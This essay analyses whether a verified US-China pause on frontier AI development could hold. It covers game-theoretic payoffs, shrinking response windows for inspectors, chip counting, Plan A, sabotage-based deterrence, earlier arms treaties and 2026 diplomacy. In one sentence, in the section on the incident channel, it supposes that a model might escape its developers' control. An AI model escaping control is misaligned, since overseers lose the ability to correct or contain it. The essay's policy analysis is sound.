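Each country values survival at 1 and full control over what follows at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out by advancing alone, which gives it full control. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and waiting lowers it by 0.2. Mutual compliance is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out, and without monitoring the two face a prisoner's dilemma.

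Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance of exposure within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If exposure comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the 1.0 from racing. A cheater therefore expects

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than the 2.5 from compliance, which requires

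m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

A cheater loses 2.2 by being caught, and a country gains 1.5 from mutual compliance compared with a race.

That gain also limits what a country will spend on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27m for each country. A country that refuses the agreement gets 1.0 from racing, so it signs only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, or

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.056.

An agreement is possible when the first limit is below the second. At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, so deterrence requires an m of 0.032, or one exposure every 31 months on average. This is well below the second limit of 0.056, so both countries have reason to sign. They may still fail to cooperate, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with monitoring.

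### Deterrence without much protection

With an m of 0.032, monitoring has a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret programme within the year. This is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats gains 0.7 over compliance if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it is exposed. With a 68 percent chance of success, the expected gain from cheating is about zero.

But a country that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so the agreement depends on both governments seeing the payoffs as they are in the model. A leader who cared more about control, or who was overconfident about hiding the programme, might go ahead. Even with the most monitoring either country would pay for, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would require an m of 0.19, more than three times as much monitoring. A government would need far cheaper monitoring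 to protect itself against a reckless rival as well as deter a calculating one.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is in the example, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. If a race is dangerous enough, waiting is worth more, so the danger that gives countries a good reason to sign an agreement can also make it hard to enforce. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 the response window is too short.

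### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries' capabilities stay fixed, but their chip factories keep running. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. In the main example, a follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would find one that began on the first day before it caught the leader, but not one that began a year later.

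A shorter window requires more monitoring. At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating cancels out the countries' gain from cooperating. At month 24, enough monitoring would still deter cheating but leave each country with 0.7, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window | Agreement holds until | If restarting takes two months |
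|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.4 months | month 31.8 | month 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.9 months | month 18.9 | month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | 13.8 months | never | never |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so the agreement doesn't fail at that point.

If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline agreement would hold only until month 10.9. A treaty that also halted the growth of computing power would keep the window from shrinking, but both countries would give up the chips' ordinary commercial uses.

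The dates also depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan treats a country as having lost its position once the cheater passes the level at which both had paused. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader kept to the pause for all 36 months, the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat in this scenario.

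### When the rivals are nearly level

A follower with more computing power of its own depends less on learning from the leader, so it catches up sooner. Against the stronger follower described earlier, which needs 7.6 months instead of 12, the agreement holds only until month 2.5. If China resembles that follower, an agreement between it and the United States would fail soon after it began at Gan's baseline cost.

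A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost, but at half the cost, the agreement could at least begin.

If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. The response window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes twelve months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months of the takeoff period, until month 22.8. Agreements between close rivals are therefore more fragile if a small lead is decisive.

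### Safety research as part of the deal

The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the takeoff model, a 36-month mutual pause lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 2.3 percent, assuming the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower also matches the leader's safety research, the risk falls further, to 1.6 percent.

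Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises the payoff for complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to spend more on monitoring. The agreement then holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. This benefit disappears only if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. They also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, cooperation is worth so much less that the baseline agreement fails almost immediately. Even at half the monitoring cost, it lasts only until month 5.3. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows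 from growing computing power and appears in every case Gan tests where a window exists.

### What inspectors could check

The most developed proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Members would also track AI chips, verify how they were used, and restrict dangerous research.

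Counting chips is easier than checking how they are used, and research on better algorithms is harder still to monitor. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, though chip smuggling shows that sales records can miss a lot. To check how the chips are used, inspectors need access to the machines or trustworthy records from them. Research on algorithms is easier to hide because it needs much less equipment, and it weakens a limit on computing power for training. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, after five years a fixed limit would allow a model that once needed 32 times as much.

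The same chips run commercial services, so inspectors would have to look inside data centres that hold trade secrets and private data. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends developing methods that confirm a chip's compliance without revealing what else it has been used for, at a price governments will accept. Baker also recommends building an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want a treaty. Baker expects that, with these preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have overcome.

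That conclusion is encouraging but conditional. Gan's model also suggests that comparable difficulty may not be good enough, because AI inspectors could have only months to find a violation, and that time could shrink each year.

### Plan A, a five-year verified pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Research is open, so each country can see what the other is learning.

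The plan in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* is meant to give both countries time to become confident that their AI systems are safe, without worrying that the other will cut corners. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would eventually join. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast discussion of the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

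Rodriguez and Cox also present the case that verification is affordable. About 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but the estimates don't include the harm from exposing secrets to a rival.

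The length of the pause is a bigger problem. If the pause in Gan's main example lasted five years, a follower that began cheating near the end could catch up in about five weeks. Deterring this would require cutting the cost of monitoring to about a sixth of Gan's baseline. Halving it would keep the agreement going for only about three years. Plan A pauses at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example, so these figures don't apply to it directly. They still suggest that inspections good enough for 2035 may be too slow for 2039 unless the countries also limit the growth of their computing power.

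The remaining 1 percent of computing power could matter too, because a covert project could catch up while the open ones are paused. Supporters of the plan argue that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which is plausible while the open ones are advancing. One project with all the undeclared chips would do at least three-quarters as much research of its own as the follower in Gan's model. If it started six months behind and learned as much from published research as the follower learns from the leader, it would catch up in about 13 or 14 months.

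One secret project is unlikely to control every undeclared chip. But the openness that helps each country see what the other is doing would also give a cheater most of the knowledge it needs. The plan would be safer if countries published their safety work and showed their capability research only to inspectors, although outside scientists would then be less likely to notice a violation.

Plan A doesn't require believing that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, the premise that accelerationists reject, according to Semafor. In the game, two countries gain from mutual restraint when the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in a race and 10 percent in a pause. Someone who thinks both risks are close to zero would have much less reason to pay for inspections.

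### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. They argue that a country would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by disabling the rival's project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, attack data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that countries make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

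The threat of sabotage can deter cheating at a lower chance of discovery than the threat to restart a race. In Gan's game, a cheater that is discovered gets 1.0 from a contested race, and a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If its rival destroys the project instead, the cheater gets nothing, and a 22 percent chance is enough. The threat of sabotage can also work when a race would be too dangerous to restart, because the country that carries it out doesn't have to build anything.

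The credibility of the threat depends on how likely and how damaging a war would be. Suppose that a successful attack restores the 2.5 from mutual compliance, while an attack that starts a war is worth −10. Attacking is then better than restarting the race only if the chance of war is below 12 percent. If war is worth −100, the threshold falls to 1.5 percent. A nuclear power would need to be very sure that an attack on another nuclear power would stay limited.

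Sabotage also needs good intelligence, and without a treaty, countries have no agreed line between ordinary development and a bid for dominance. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. An attack on a harmless project could start the conflict that deterrence was meant to prevent. If progress came mainly from better algorithms, there might be no obvious target.

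Katzke and Futerman treat the same readiness to attack as a reason not to race, but in Root's model the prospect of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. The threat of sabotage also undermines inspection, because countries have good reason to hide data centres that they fear will be attacked.

### What made earlier agreements hold

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because an agreement has to make each country's weapons visible enough to prove compliance, and the same information can help a rival attack. For example, a rival could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets for sabotage.

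Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources and leaves out this danger. Suppose opening its data centres reduces each country's security by the equivalent of 0.5. Each country's gain from the agreement then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement fails before month 6. Baker's privacy-preserving methods could reduce this loss by hiding what the chips do, but they wouldn't hide the chips' locations.

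The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in 1991. A 1989 American assessment of its verification distinguished three tasks: gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Hiding another 100 would have added less than 2 percent and wouldn't have removed the other side's ability to retaliate, so inspectors didn't need to find every violation quickly. An AI agreement would have some of the same protection against hidden violations if Fearon is right that AGI wouldn't overcome nuclear deterrence, but it would have none if a few months of secret research could be decisive.

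The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses, as AI chips do, so the existence of a laboratory proved little. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but inspectors inside one would still have difficulty telling what the chips were being used for.

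The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded with nearly every country taking part. Gan cites economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

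Detection under the Montreal Protocol could be slow. In 2018, scientists reported that atmospheric measurements showed emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. The six-year delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly and nobody could gain a decisive advantage by making CFC-11. The longest response window in Gan's example is one year, a sixth of that delay.

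The protocol is therefore a better model for getting countries to join than for catching cheats. An AI agreement could copy its trade rules by giving members access to chips and advanced models that outsiders couldn't buy. Members would then gain more from complying, and one that cheated could lose that access before the race ended. But if a member could divert the chips to a secret programme, the others would have less time to respond.

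### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. Roytburg (2026) reported their first AI dialogue in September, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported that a further "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

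Right after the visit, Trump rejected closer cooperation. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as explaining on 26 September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later, on the day of the White House Accord, he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

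Trump's reasoning is stronger against sharing technology than against a verified pause, which would freeze the American lead instead of giving it away. If the leader in Gan's game expects 60 percent of control in a race, it gains 1.62 from mutual compliance and the follower gains 1.38. The follower is then more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. A confident leader therefore has more reason to worry about verification than about the pause itself. Trump could still object that inspections would reveal American methods, or that the lead would grow if the race continued.

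In October, after the rejection, the US and China were still discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

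The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thought the agreement was compatible with continued competition and wanted American labs to keep their lead. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because a strike looks the same whether a person or a machine ordered it.

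The incident channel is more useful, but it serves a different purpose from monitoring. A country might report that one of its models had escaped control, since both sides would want to contain the danger, but it has no reason to report a secret advance. Even the channel's basic operation was unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. None of these steps gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

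The United States is trying to preserve its lead by limiting China's access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. By making it harder for China to catch up, chip controls could also lengthen the response window and make a later agreement easier to enforce. But China is building its own chip industry, and inspectors couldn't use American sales records to count chips made there. Restrictions that apply whatever China does also give it no reason to accept inspections, unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which a country could escape by joining the treaty.

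Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up much of the meeting, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
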